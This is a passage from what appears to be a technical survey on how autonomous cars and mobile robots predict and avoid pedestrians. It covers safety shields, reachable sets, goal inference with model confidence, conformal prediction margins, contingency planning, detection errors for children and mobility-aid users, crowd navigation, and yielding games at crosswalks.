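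The earlier formula for a pedestrian walking into a car's path shows the same effect. Suppose she is 1 metre from the path, and the car brakes at 6 m/s² without delay. If she can move at 2 m/s, the car can always stop or get its front past her at speeds up to 22 km/h. If the designer assumes that she moves at no more than 1 m/s, the limit rises to 43 km/h. She can still move at 2 m/s, but if she does, the designer's assumption makes her responsible for avoiding a collision.

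A designer can reasonably give part of this job to an adult driver, who has a license and can see the merging car. A toddler can't do her part, so restricting her movements in the game leaves her less protected. Leung and colleagues propose learning these limits from traffic data and from people's judgments about which maneuvers are acceptable.

### Shields for learned controllers

A shield sits between a learned controller and the machine it controls. It blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state and lets the others through. Engineers can work out which actions to block by solving a game like the one above, often in a simplified world with a finite number of positions and moves.

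The solution normally assumes that the shield has everyone's current position. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to delayed observations. Suppose a pedestrian's position reaches the shield 0.3 seconds late. At up to 2 m/s, she could be anywhere within 60 centimetres of the reported position, so the shield must allow only actions that are safe wherever she is in that area. The delay also adds 60 centimetres to the radius of every later disk, which increases the area after three seconds from 113 to 137 m².

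Cano Córdoba tested the delay-resilient shields in the driving simulator CARLA. Further experiments in a simulated parking lot with a pedestrian compared automatic emergency braking with a probabilistic shield, which is based on how likely a collision is rather than on ruling out every possible one. With either kind of shield, a real car would have to handle varying delays, and a shield built for a 0.3-second delay offers no guarantee when the data arrive after 0.5 seconds.

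In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) attached a simpler guard to TFv6, a leading learned driving system. The guard applies five rules, including one for pedestrians and one based on a stopping distance like the one in RSS. If a steering, throttle or brake command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the closest command that doesn't.

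In simulation, the guard reduced the share of routes with pedestrian collisions from 6.3% to 3.0%. On routes with unfamiliar versions of a hazard, the car completed 81% cleanly, up from 71%. The car also ran out of time on more routes, because the guard can only slow it down. Halving collisions is a large improvement but still far from a guarantee, partly because the guard corrects one command at a time and keeps no complete fail-safe plan. If the learned system heads into the oncoming lane, the guard can stop the car but can't provide a better route.

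### What breaks the guarantee

Every method in this section starts from a list of the people nearby. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects everyone as soon as they enter its field of view. If it misses someone, the program computes no reachable set for her and may approve a plan that goes through her. Koschi's program accounts for hidden people by placing imaginary road users wherever the view is blocked, but this doesn't help a person in plain view whom the detector misses. The guard on TFv6 partly addresses this by also braking for solid objects that the radar picks up but the camera doesn't recognize.

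The set may be too small even for someone the car has detected. Koschi and colleagues' sets contained all the recorded movements of the 400 pedestrians they were tested on, but those pedestrians were all walking. For a standing person, the model allows only 30 centimetres of movement in the first second, plus margins for body size and measurement error. The child in the earlier example, who accelerated at 2 m/s², moved a metre in that time.

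The program raises its limits when it measures a higher speed or acceleration, but the new limits apply only from the next cycle. By then, the stored fail-safe plan may lead into the child's path, and there may be no time to find another. Pek and Althoff argue that if a collision still happens, someone else must have broken a traffic rule. That doesn't follow if the limits are wrong, because no rule forbids a child from starting to run on a crosswalk.

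Crowds can make the proof impossible to find, though they don't make it false. If people stand every 10 metres along a sidewalk and each can move at 2 m/s in any direction, their disks merge within three seconds and cover the nearest 3.3 metres of the road, roughly one lane. A car at 50 km/h in that lane then has nowhere to stop that is certain to be clear. It can slow down to shorten the time its proof must cover, or assume that people will follow traffic rules and stay on the sidewalk.

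More people also mean more computation. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff deal with this by computing a rough, overly cautious answer first and refining it while time remains. The car then has an answer when it needs one, but in a dense crowd the answer may be that no movement is provably safe, so the car stays where it is.

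## Predicting intentions and knowing when the prediction is wrong

Reachable sets don't show where people are likely to go, and in a crowd, a car that relies on them can have no provably safe plan. An agent that predicts people's movements can keep going in a crowd, provided it notices when a prediction is wrong. Many prediction methods first work out what the person is trying to reach.

### Inferring a goal from movement

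A common model of human movement is "noisily rational". It assumes that people usually choose the action that serves their goal best, but sometimes choose a worse one. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, give the probability of an action as

$$P(u \mid x;\beta,g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u;g)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u';g)}}$$

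Here *x* is the person's position, *u* is the step she takes and *g* is her assumed goal. *Q* is the value of that step for reaching the goal, and β determines how strongly she favors better steps. In their main example, people prefer the shortest route, so *Q* is minus the length of the step and the distance still to go:

$$Q(x,u;g) = -\lVert u\rVert - \lVert x+u-g\rVert$$

Suppose a woman's goal is 10 metres to the north, and she can take a one-metre step in any of four directions. A step north leaves 9 metres to go, so *Q* is −10. The table gives the probability of each step for three values of β.

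| Step | *Q* | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | −10 | 25% | 54% | 90% |
| East or west (each) | −11.05 | 25% | 19% | 5% |
| South | −12 | 25% | 7% | 0.4% |

If β is zero, she moves at random. The higher it is, the more reliably she heads straight for the goal.

An agent can use Bayes' rule to infer her goal from her steps. Suppose she might be going to a bus stop 10 metres north or a shop 10 metres west, and both are equally likely at first. With β at 2.75, the probability that she steps north is 90% if she is going to the bus stop and 5% if she is going to the shop. After one step north, the probability that she is going to the bus stop rises to 95%.

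This calculation can only compare the goals on its list. If she steps east instead, she gets closer to neither the bus stop nor the shop. But that step has a probability of 5% if she is going to the bus stop and only 0.4% if she is going to the shop. The agent therefore becomes 93% sure that she is going to the bus stop, even though she may well be going somewhere else.

### Model confidence

Fisac and colleagues treat β, usually called the rationality coefficient, as model confidence, a running estimate of how well the model fits the person the robot is observing. Researchers traditionally interpret a low β as irrational behavior, but the model can also predict a sensible person's movements badly, for example when she walks around a puddle that the robot can't detect.

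The robot starts with a belief *b*(β) about which values of β are likely and updates it after every step:

$$b_{new}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x;\beta,g)\,b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid x;\beta',g)\,b(\beta')}$$

Take just two versions of the model, a confident one with β at 2.75 and an unconfident one with β at zero, and give them equal weight. The woman then steps east. The confident model gave that step a probability of 0.05 and the unconfident one 0.25, so the confident model's new weight is

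$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5} \approx 0.17$$

If she takes a second step that is just as unlikely, the confident model's weight falls to 0.04. The forecast mixes the two models according to their weights, so it widens as the confident model's weight falls.

| | Weight of the confident model | Forecast chance that the next step is sideways |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 30% |
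| After one sideways step | 0.17 | 43% |
| After two sideways steps | 0.04 | 48% |
| After three further steps towards the goal | 0.65 | 24% |

Confidence falls faster than it recovers, which suits a safety system. This is because a sideways step is five times more likely under the unconfident model, while a step towards the goal is only 3.6 times more likely under the confident one. Fisac and colleagues found that about ten values of β were enough, which keeps the update fast. Their program also slowly moves the weights back towards equality, so that old observations matter less, and it can estimate the goal and β together.

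### From forecast to collision probability

Repeating the forecast step by step gives the probability that the person will be at each position at each future moment. The robot's own position is also uncertain, because wind and simplified physics make it stray from its planned path. Fisac and colleagues compute the largest possible deviation in advance, using the worst-case reachability methods described earlier. The robot then plans as if it filled the entire region it could occupy within that deviation. The collision probability at each moment is the sum of the probabilities of all positions where the person would be too close to any part of the region. The planner rejects any point on a path where the collision probability exceeds 1%.

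The program uses the highest probability at any single moment as the risk for the whole path, which is optimistic. If the risk is 1% at each of ten moments, the risk for the whole path could be from 1% to 10%, but the program would use 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the robot keeps replanning, so it can change course as the estimated risk rises.

A wider forecast can also make a dangerous path look safe. Suppose a path is too close to a person if she is anywhere in a square with 50-centimetre sides. If she is equally likely to be anywhere within 2 metres of her last position, the chance that she is in that square is 2%, and the planner rejects the path. If the robot has less information and the forecast widens to 3 metres, the chance falls to 0.9% and the planner accepts the path. A planner that avoids the whole reachable set doesn't have this problem, because it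 rejects any path that comes too close to somewhere she could be, however unlikely she is to be there.

### The quadcopter demonstration

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small quadcopter flying through the same space. They planned its motion with a speed limit of 0.25 m/s in each direction, about a quarter of walking speed, so it could hardly dodge someone at the last moment. They compared their method with two versions that fixed β, one at a low value and one at a high one.

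When people walked straight to a goal on the robot's list, all three versions performed about equally well. When people had to go around a coffee spill that wasn't in the robot's model, the version that updated its confidence almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer to people. The updating version also reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a place that wasn't on the list, all three versions kept similar distances, but the updating version was several seconds faster.

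Surprisingly, keeping confidence permanently low was no safer around the coffee spill. The effect of wide forecasts described above may partly explain this, though the experiment didn't test it.

The simulations replayed recorded walks, so nobody could react to the quadcopter. The researchers also flew a real one around a person, but their model assumes that people ignore the robot. That assumption is reasonable for a small drone that keeps out of the way, but much less so for a car.

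### Setting a margin from past errors

An agent can also estimate how wrong its forecasts might be without modeling why people move as they do. Conformal prediction does this by setting the width of the forecast region from past errors. Developers record *N* walks that they didn't use to train the forecaster. For each one, they measure the largest distance between the predicted path and the real one. They then sort these errors from smallest to largest and use the *k*-th as the margin *r*, where

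$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and α is the share of misses they accept. With 99 walks and an α of 10%, they take the 90th smallest error. If that is 60 centimetres, the agent stays out of a strip extending 60 centimetres to each side of every new predicted path, and adds whatever distance it would normally keep from a person. The guarantee is

$$P(\text{new error} \le r) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds if the new walk is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all 100 walks were equally likely to occur in any order. The new walk's prediction error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest. This works for any forecaster, because larger errors produce a wider margin. But for a miss rate of α, developers need at least 1/α − 1 recordings, which is 99 for 1% and almost a million for one in a million.

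The guarantee is also only an average over all the sets of recordings that developers might have collected, so a developer with an unlucky set gets less coverage. Binny and Dixit (2025) point this out in *Who Moved My Distribution?* and use a stricter version that allows for it.

Margins have to be wide because forecasting errors are very uneven. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) reports an average error of 19 centimetres, rising to 50 centimetres at the end of the forecast. But 6,033 forecasts ended more than a metre from the pedestrian's actual position, even after training with more emphasis on safety had cut that number from 7,521. *Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information* (2026) reports turning, speeding up and slowing down separately from steady walking,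 which is much easier to predict and would otherwise dominate the results. A pedestrian who steps off the curb is usually making one of these harder-to-predict movements.

### When the agent changes people's behavior

People walk differently around an agent when it changes how it moves. Suppose developers record pedestrians around a slow car that keeps its distance, find that the forecasts are accurate, and then let the car drive closer. Pedestrians may now hurry, stop or step back, so the forecast errors measured earlier no longer apply. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) explains that recordings made without a robot have the same problem, because people react to robots differently than to each other.

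In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car. They deliberately left this reaction out of the forecaster and aimed for 90% coverage. With a fixed margin of about 54 centimetres, coverage fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating after each change in the car's plan also failed in the early rounds, because each new margin came from data on the previous plan.

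Their solution adds an allowance for the reaction to the next plan:

$$r_{new} \ge q + L\Delta$$

Here *q* is the margin measured under the current plan, and Δ is the largest change in the car's commands. *L* limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift for a given change in those commands. The car starts with a very large margin and reduces it over several rounds. In the simulation, the margin settled at about 78 centimetres and coverage stayed on target throughout.

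This is an improvement, but it requires a value for *L* and a starting margin that is already safe. Developers can estimate *L* from data, but a frightened child may react more strongly than anyone in that data. The simulation also used 1,000 runs per round. A fleet could collect that many encounters, but would have to repeat this after each change in how its cars drive.

Binny and Dixit also recalibrated repeatedly in simulations where small vehicles tried to avoid each other. The table gives the share of positions that fell outside the forecast regions.

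| | Accepted misses | Calibrated once | Recalibrated repeatedly | Recalibrated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | 15% | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Three vehicles | 10% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |

A single calibration can therefore make the regions too large or too small. With two vehicles, the regions were too large and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other, so only 90.5% of runs succeeded, compared with 97% after recalibration and retraining. With three, the regions were far too small, yet only 2.3% of runs ended in a collision, because a vehicle can stray from its forecast without hitting anything. Recalibration also didn't always stabilize the margins, which started to change again after more rounds in the three-vehicle case without retraining.

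*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* simulates how people would react to the robot's latest plan instead of collecting new data each time. The robot sets its margin from the prediction errors in the simulation, plans again and repeats. This is faster and safer than experimenting on pedestrians, but the margin's reliability depends on how closely the simulated people match real ones.

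### Planning for several intentions at once

Sometimes an agent can list what a person might do but can't yet tell which it will be. *I-Planner* (Park, Park and Manocha, 2016) presents an early method for handling this with a robot arm working beside a person. The robot forecasts the person's movement for each possible action and weights each forecast by that action's probability. If two actions are equally likely, each forecast gets a weight of one half. But the two movements usually look alike at first, so the forecasts overlap, and in the shared region their weights add up to one.

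Contingency planning goes further by preparing a separate response to each intention while keeping the beginning of the plan the same. *RACP* (2024) formulates this as choosing the plan that minimizes

$$J_{shared}(\tau_{0:t_b}) + \sum_{\lambda} p(\lambda)\,J_{conting}(\tau_{t_b:T},\lambda)$$

where λ is a possible intention and *p*(λ) its probability. The plan τ is the same for every intention until the branching time *t<sub>b</sub>*, when the agent expects to know which one is right. After that, it has one branch for each intention, up to the planning horizon *T*. *J* is the cost of each part, such as delay or hard braking.

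For example, a car at 50 km/h is 30 metres from a pedestrian who may cross or wait, and it should be able to predict which in 1.5 seconds. If it holds its speed until then, it will have 9 metres left and need 16 to stop, even braking at 6 m/s². If it brakes at about 1.6 m/s² for those 1.5 seconds, it slows to 41 km/h and can still just stop in time, ignoring any further response time. If she waits, it has lost only 9 km/h. Braking from the start as if she would cross would have required twice the deceleration.

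The branch in which she crosses has to be safe, however unlikely it is. If the planner only weighted the penalty for a collision by its probability, it might choose a plan that leads to a collision in that branch when *p*(λ) was small enough.

*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters et al., 2023) also models the pedestrian's reaction to the robot, which changes with the robot's uncertainty about her. If the branching time equals the planning horizon, the plan never branches, and the robot needs a single course of action that suits every intention. A shorter branching time gives the robot more freedom but is dangerous if the pedestrian hasn't made her intention clear by then. *RACP* addresses this danger by updating the probabilities as new measurements arrive and adding a measure of risk to the plan.

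The problem is much larger when several people are involved. Three pedestrians who might each cross or wait give eight combinations, and their intentions may become clear at different times. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) orders people by when their intentions should become clear and splits the plan one person at a time. However, it treats the estimated branching times as fixed within each round of planning.

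### People whose movements reveal little

These methods work best for someone who walks steadily towards a recognizable goal. A drunk man who sways and changes direction is harder to predict, but tracking the model's confidence works fairly well for him, because his odd steps soon lower that confidence, which widens the forecast.

The method may be less safe around a confused man, because he can walk steadily towards a bus stop and then turn into the road. The robot's confidence in its prediction is highest just before he turns. In the example above, the confident model's weight falls to 0.04 only after two unexpected one-metre steps, by which time he may be 2 metres into the road.

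Another weakness is that the robot can become surer of its model when a toddler stands still, although she has revealed nothing about where she will go. The earlier example left out the option of standing still. In Fisac and colleagues' formula, standing still carries no penalty, so its *Q* is −10, the same as for a step straight towards the goal. With this option included, the confident model gives it a probability of 47% and the unconfident one 20%. If nothing else changes the weights, three observations of her standing still raise the confident model's weight from 0.50 to 0.93. A designer could prevent this by capping the model confidence for young children.

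Contingency planning is similarly difficult with toddlers, because nobody knows when a toddler's intention will become clear, and it may change a second later. The safest choice is a plan without branches that is safe whether or not the toddler runs.

Wheelchair users may look unpredictable when they are not. A woman who needs a dropped curb may first move away from her destination, which a model based on the shortest route gives a low probability. The forecast then covers a wider range of paths, so the agent is more cautious than it needs to be. Adding dropped curbs to the map would solve much of this problem.

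### Errors by group

*VLM-VPI* (2026) notes that children behave less predictably than adults and accept shorter gaps in traffic, while current systems use the same safety margins for all ages. Xu and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Out-of-distribution Challenges in Connected Vehicle-Infrastructure-Pedestrian Systems*, measured how much age affects forecasts. They tested two leading models, BiTraP and SGNet, on three datasets of video filmed from cars. The models used half a second of data on each pedestrian to predict the next second and a half. The table compares children up to age 14 with adults under 65. The last column gives the square root, which shows roughly how much larger the typical error is.

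| Model | Dataset | Squared error for children | Typical error for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiTraP | JAAD (mostly Ukraine) | 23% higher | 11% higher |
| BiTraP | PIE (Toronto) | 217% higher | 78% higher |
| BiTraP | TITAN (Tokyo) | 25% higher | 12% higher |
| SGNet | PIE (Toronto) | 254% higher | 88% higher |

SGNet's squared error on PIE was 42% higher for people aged 65 and over than for other adults. On JAAD, though, all the models were more accurate for older people than for other adults, which Xu and Wang attribute mainly to noise. A version of BiTraP that makes 20 guesses and is scored only on the best one did worst on adults in JAAD.

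The figures for children are uncertain because children make up only 0.9% of the pedestrians in PIE and 1.4% in TITAN, and many of the differences from adults were not statistically significant. The models' errors are also measured as distances in the camera image, where a nearby person's movements look larger. Xu and Wang suspect that annotators label distant, unclear figures as adults. If so, the labelled children are closer to the camera on average, which would exaggerate the gap between children and adults.

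Children are also harder to detect. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors, and all of them missed children significantly more often than adults, with an average difference in miss rates of 20.14%. Children's smaller size in the image is a likely reason, since undetected pedestrians of all ages tended to appear small.

The main driving datasets don't record who uses a mobility aid, so developers can't use them to check errors for people with disabilities. Xu and Wang cite research showing that pedestrians in wheelchairs are 36% more likely than others to be killed by a vehicle. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal parking lot and trained seven detectors on the recordings. The most accurate detector overall scored 72% for wheelchair users, 44% for pedestrians without an aid and 9% for cane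 users. Scores are higher when a detector finds people, classifies them correctly and avoids false alarms.

So wheelchair users needn't be hard to detect once developers include them in the training data. But the volunteers were graduate students, who may not have moved like people who use these aids every day. The detector scored low on cane users partly because it confused them with other pedestrians, since a cane is thin and hard to see. A car that makes this mistake still detects a person, but it can't give them the extra care that Austrian law, for example, requires for someone with a white cane.

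Knowing which group a person belongs to helps predict their movement. In *Trajectory Prediction for Heterogeneous Agents*, de Almeida, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave several forecasting methods the type of road user or the person's task, such as carrying a large object, and accuracy improved in most settings. When some groups were rare in the data, simpler methods based on maps of typical movement could outperform deep learning.

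Developers could also use conformal prediction to set a separate margin for each group. A single margin, like a percentile bound on speed, could cover 99% of the pedestrians in PIE without covering any of the children. To guarantee 99% coverage for both children and wheelchair users, developers would need at least 99 recordings of each. If the car can't identify a person's group, it has to use the widest margin among the groups she might belong to.

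## Avoiding paralysis and making the agent's own intentions clear

An agent that keeps a wide margin around everyone who is hard to predict can be left with no clear path and stop in a busy street, even though people would have let it through. To keep moving, it has to take into account how people respond to it, and they can respond well only if they can tell what it is about to do.

### The freezing robot problem

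*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem. When a crowd becomes too complex for a robot's planner, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive maneuvers. For example, if four people walk towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide, and the region where the planner forecasts each person could be is a metre wide, the four regions can block the whole corridor.

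Trautman and Krause argue that better forecasts would do little to stop a robot from freezing in a crowd. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide knows exactly where four people in a corridor will walk, and the gaps between them are 50 centimetres wide. The robot has no way through on those forecasts, but two of the people would probably each move 10 centimetres aside for it. The forecasts leave this out because they predict how people would walk if the robot weren't there. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also argues that a robot that doesn't anticipate cooperation will take highly evasive action even if it knows everyone's path.

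Some robots avoid freezing by staying out of dense areas. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians might hem a robot in and steers it around that zone. In difficult tests, this reduced freezing by more than 80%. But it requires a way around, which a full corridor doesn't have.

### Expecting people to make room

Trautman and Krause's remedy is to forecast the robot's path and everyone else's together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, give the probability of a combination of paths as

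$$p(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\psi(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n)\prod_i p(f_i)$$

Here *f<sub>R</sub>* is the robot's path, *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f<sub>n</sub>* are the people's, and *p*(*f<sub>i</sub>*) is the separate forecast for each of them, including the robot. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor ψ lowers the probability of any combination in which two of them come too close:

$$\psi=\prod_{i<j}\prod_{\tau}\left(1-\alpha\,e^{-|f_i(\tau)-f_j(\tau)|/2h^2}\right)$$

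Here |*f<sub>i</sub>*(τ) − *f<sub>j</sub>*(τ)| is the distance between *i* and *j* at time τ, *h* sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model rules out close encounters. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the next step along its own path, and recalculates.

Suppose a woman and a robot approach each other head-on. Her separate forecast gives an 80% chance that she walks straight on and a 20% chance that she steps aside. If ψ is 0.01 when both go straight and 1 when she steps aside, the chance that she steps aside for a robot that keeps going becomes

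$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times 0.01}\approx 0.96$$

The robot can now plan to go straight, although it has learned nothing new about her. The increase from 20% to 96% comes entirely from the assumption that people avoid collisions.

Trautman and colleagues tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, a small wheeled robot made 488 runs of 6 metres through unscripted crowds. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

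| How the robot forecast people | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Together, with one known goal per person | 89 | 28% |
| Together, with several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |

The robot that forecast each person's movement separately often crept along the walls looking for a clear path and had too little room there. A fourth planner, which slowed or stopped for anyone ahead, was always safe but made no progress above 0.55 people per square metre.

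The headline figures somewhat exaggerate the benefit of cooperative planning, because the planner that forecast people separately happened to meet denser crowds. If the best cooperative planner had met the same mix of crowds, and failed as often at each density as it did in its own runs, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs. That is still half the other planner's failure rate, although some densities had only two or three runs. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, every planner tested at that density consistently failed.

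### People who have not noticed the robot

The cafeteria robot was originally a wheeled base with a laptop and a camera at a height of 3 feet (90 centimetres). In crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, customers hardly noticed it. Trautman and colleagues gave it a torso of camera arms, a head with a tablet for a face, and a sun hat. People evidently need to know that the robot is there to cooperate with it.

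If the woman in the corridor hasn't noticed the robot, it doesn't influence her, and the chance that she steps aside remains 20%. If the robot estimates only a 50% chance that she has noticed it, it should put the chance that she steps aside at 58%, halfway between 20% and 96%. The model used in the cafeteria doesn't account for whether people have noticed the robot, so it predicts the same cooperation from everyone.

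A robot can often tell that a man is looking at his phone because his head is down. It can slow down, make a sound and expect him to make room only after he looks up. He is inattentive but can cooperate within a second or two.

A blind woman is harder to judge. Her face may point at the robot, so a system that estimates attention from head direction may wrongly register that she has seen it. She may hear the robot without knowing which side it will pass on. If she is following a wall, stepping aside could make her lose her way. A white cane would be a better clue than her face, but detectors easily miss canes, so her safety can't depend on the robot recognizing that she is blind.

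A safer design relies on people's cooperation only to make progress. The robot may try a path that will open if people make room, provided it also keeps a fail-safe plan that works if they don't. The cafeteria robot can easily keep such a plan, because at its top speed of 0.3 m/s it can stop in half a second, within 15 centimetres. A car at 30 km/h needs about 10 metres to stop, so it has to give up on cooperation much earlier. Even the slow robot should keep the blind woman's path clear rather than just stop in front of her, since she may walk into it.

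### Planning around the agent's effect on people

An agent can also choose its actions for the response they will produce. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars That Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, treat driving as two linked choices:

$$u_H^*(u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_R,u_H),\qquad u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R} R_R\bigl(u_R,u_H^*(u_R)\bigr)$$

The person responds to the car's action *u<sub>R</sub>* with whatever action *u<sub>H</sub>* best serves their own aims, *R<sub>H</sub>*. The car predicts this response for each action it might take, then picks the action that, together with the response, best serves its own aims, *R<sub>R</sub>*. For example, a car that needs to change lanes might start to move over because it predicts that the driver behind will then slow down. If it assumes that the driver won't react, it may wait indefinitely for a gap.

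The method depends on the estimate of *R<sub>H</sub>*. If the driver behind is asleep or determined to keep the car out, they won't respond as predicted. The equations also don't limit how much inconvenience the car may cause, unless designers put a limit into *R<sub>R</sub>*.

Sadigh and colleagues' second paper of 2016, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, concerns actions that help the car learn about a person. Suppose a car is waiting at a crossing and can't tell whether a man at the curb is paying attention, so it starts at 50%. It creeps forward 30 centimetres. If an attentive person would visibly react 80% of the time and an inattentive one 10%, his reaction or lack of one is informative:

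| | Chance that he is attentive |
|---|---|
| Before the car moves | 50% |
| If he reacts | 89% |
| If he doesn't react | 18% |

If a pedestrian doesn't react to the car's movement, the car should keep waiting. This also protects a blind pedestrian who doesn't notice the movement, as long as the car never treats her stillness as permission to go.

Probing puts pressure on people who never agreed to it. The man at the curb may step back, lose his turn or be frightened, just so a machine can resolve its uncertainty. One reply is that people already probe each other, as when drivers creep forward at junctions. Pedestrians probe vehicles too. In *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024), some participants waved at simulated automated cars to find out what the cars would do. Another reply is that an agent that never probes must either wait longer or guess,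 and a wrong guess could do more harm than a small movement.

These replies justify only some probes. A driver who edges forward makes a single choice and can see a frightened face, whereas a company that programs a probe repeats it across a fleet. And a pedestrian who waves at a car doesn't endanger it. A reasonable limit would be to allow only probes that someone can ignore without being hurt or losing their turn. Creeping forward 30 centimetres well short of a crosswalk would usually be within this limit, but edging into the crosswalk while someone is deciding whether to cross would not.

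### The yielding game

Waiting for everyone would reduce a car's need to probe, but it might not work. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) explains why by comparing a crosswalk to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In the table's example, whoever waits loses 5 seconds, and a collision is as bad as losing 10,000 seconds. The pedestrian's result comes first in each cell.

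| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian waits** | −5, −5 | −5, 0 |
| **Pedestrian goes** | 0, −5 | −10,000, −10,000 |

If the pedestrian crosses, she saves 5 seconds but risks losing 10,000. Crossing is worth it only if the chance that the car won't yield is below 1 in 2,000. With human drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted, she may decide to wait. If she knows the car always yields, she should always cross, and on a busy street the car may hardly move. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) similarly finds, using its own payoffs, that stopping is always the automated car's best choice, so pedestrians and cyclists become bolder.

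Millard-Ball's argument depends on pedestrians recognizing automated cars and on the cars having enough room to brake. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that pedestrians may hesitate to step out while human drivers are still common. Slow cars aren't necessarily bad. Millard-Ball suggests that cities could respond with fences and stricter jaywalking enforcement, or redesign their centers around people on foot.

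In this example, a car could deter the pedestrian only if it had more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of driving into her, which no regulator should accept. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) discusses the milder threat of coming uncomfortably close. If she dislikes a close pass as much as losing 50 seconds, a 1 in 10 chance of one makes her indifferent between going and waiting. Either threat works only on people who perceive it, so a toddler or a blind pedestrian would bear the risk without being deterred.

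### Experiments with pedestrians

Soni and Fox used a real vehicle to test a strategy based on the game. The vehicle repeatedly chose between full and half speed, with a small chance of not yielding even at close range. A passenger could stop it at any time by releasing a handle. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed in front of it 20 times. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the encounters where pedestrian and vehicle were on course to collide.

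That percentage is weak evidence about real streets. The vehicle moved at only 0.2 m/s, and the volunteers had to take small steps to match its speed. The experimenter also changed the vehicle's starting position based on who won the previous round, to keep the contests close. Soni and Fox didn't compare the strategy with a vehicle that always yields, so the experiment doesn't show how much time the strategy saved.

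The volunteers became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts, but the best fit implied that avoiding a "crash" was worth only 3 seconds of delay to them. They knew the passenger would stop the vehicle, and the figure may partly reflect dislike of a close pass. The passenger made three emergency stops. The volunteers involved said they had been testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this protection. So at least a few people take advantage of a vehicle they know will stop.

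Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, had 33 people repeatedly cross a public road in China for 20 minutes among robotaxis and ordinary traffic. The participants' trust in automated vehicles rose, and those who reported more mistakes as pedestrians, such as crossing without looking, trusted the vehicles more. Chang and colleagues suggest that the cars' safe responses to these mistakes reinforced that trust. But their results don't show that trust rose faster in this group, so these people may have been more trusting from the start. All participants had normal mobility and normal or corrected vision, and only two were over 55.

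Neither experiment shows that pedestrians will block traffic once they get used to automated cars. Trusting these cars is also different from exploiting them. An inattentive person who trusts a car too much needs more protection from it, and making the car more threatening would be a poor way to protect them.

### More assertive robotaxis

Waymo has nevertheless made its taxis less deferential. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says the company wants its cars to be "confidently assertive". Ludwick says this was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

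A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front in a crosswalk. That may be safe if he keeps walking, but the car still has to be able to stop in case he turns back for a dropped glove or a toddler is following a few steps behind.

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo reports a 93% reduction in injury crashes involving pedestrians, but neither this figure nor the close calls isolate the effect of the new driving style. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare the same streets before and after the change, counting both how often the cars hit people and how often people had to stop or step back.

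A car can be assertive without being threatening if it takes its turn promptly and makes its intention obvious. Much of the hesitation at crossings comes from people not knowing what a vehicle will do.

### Legible and predictable motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities that designers often treat as one but that can conflict. Motion is legible if an onlooker can quickly and confidently infer its goal, and predictable if it matches what an onlooker who already knows the goal would expect.

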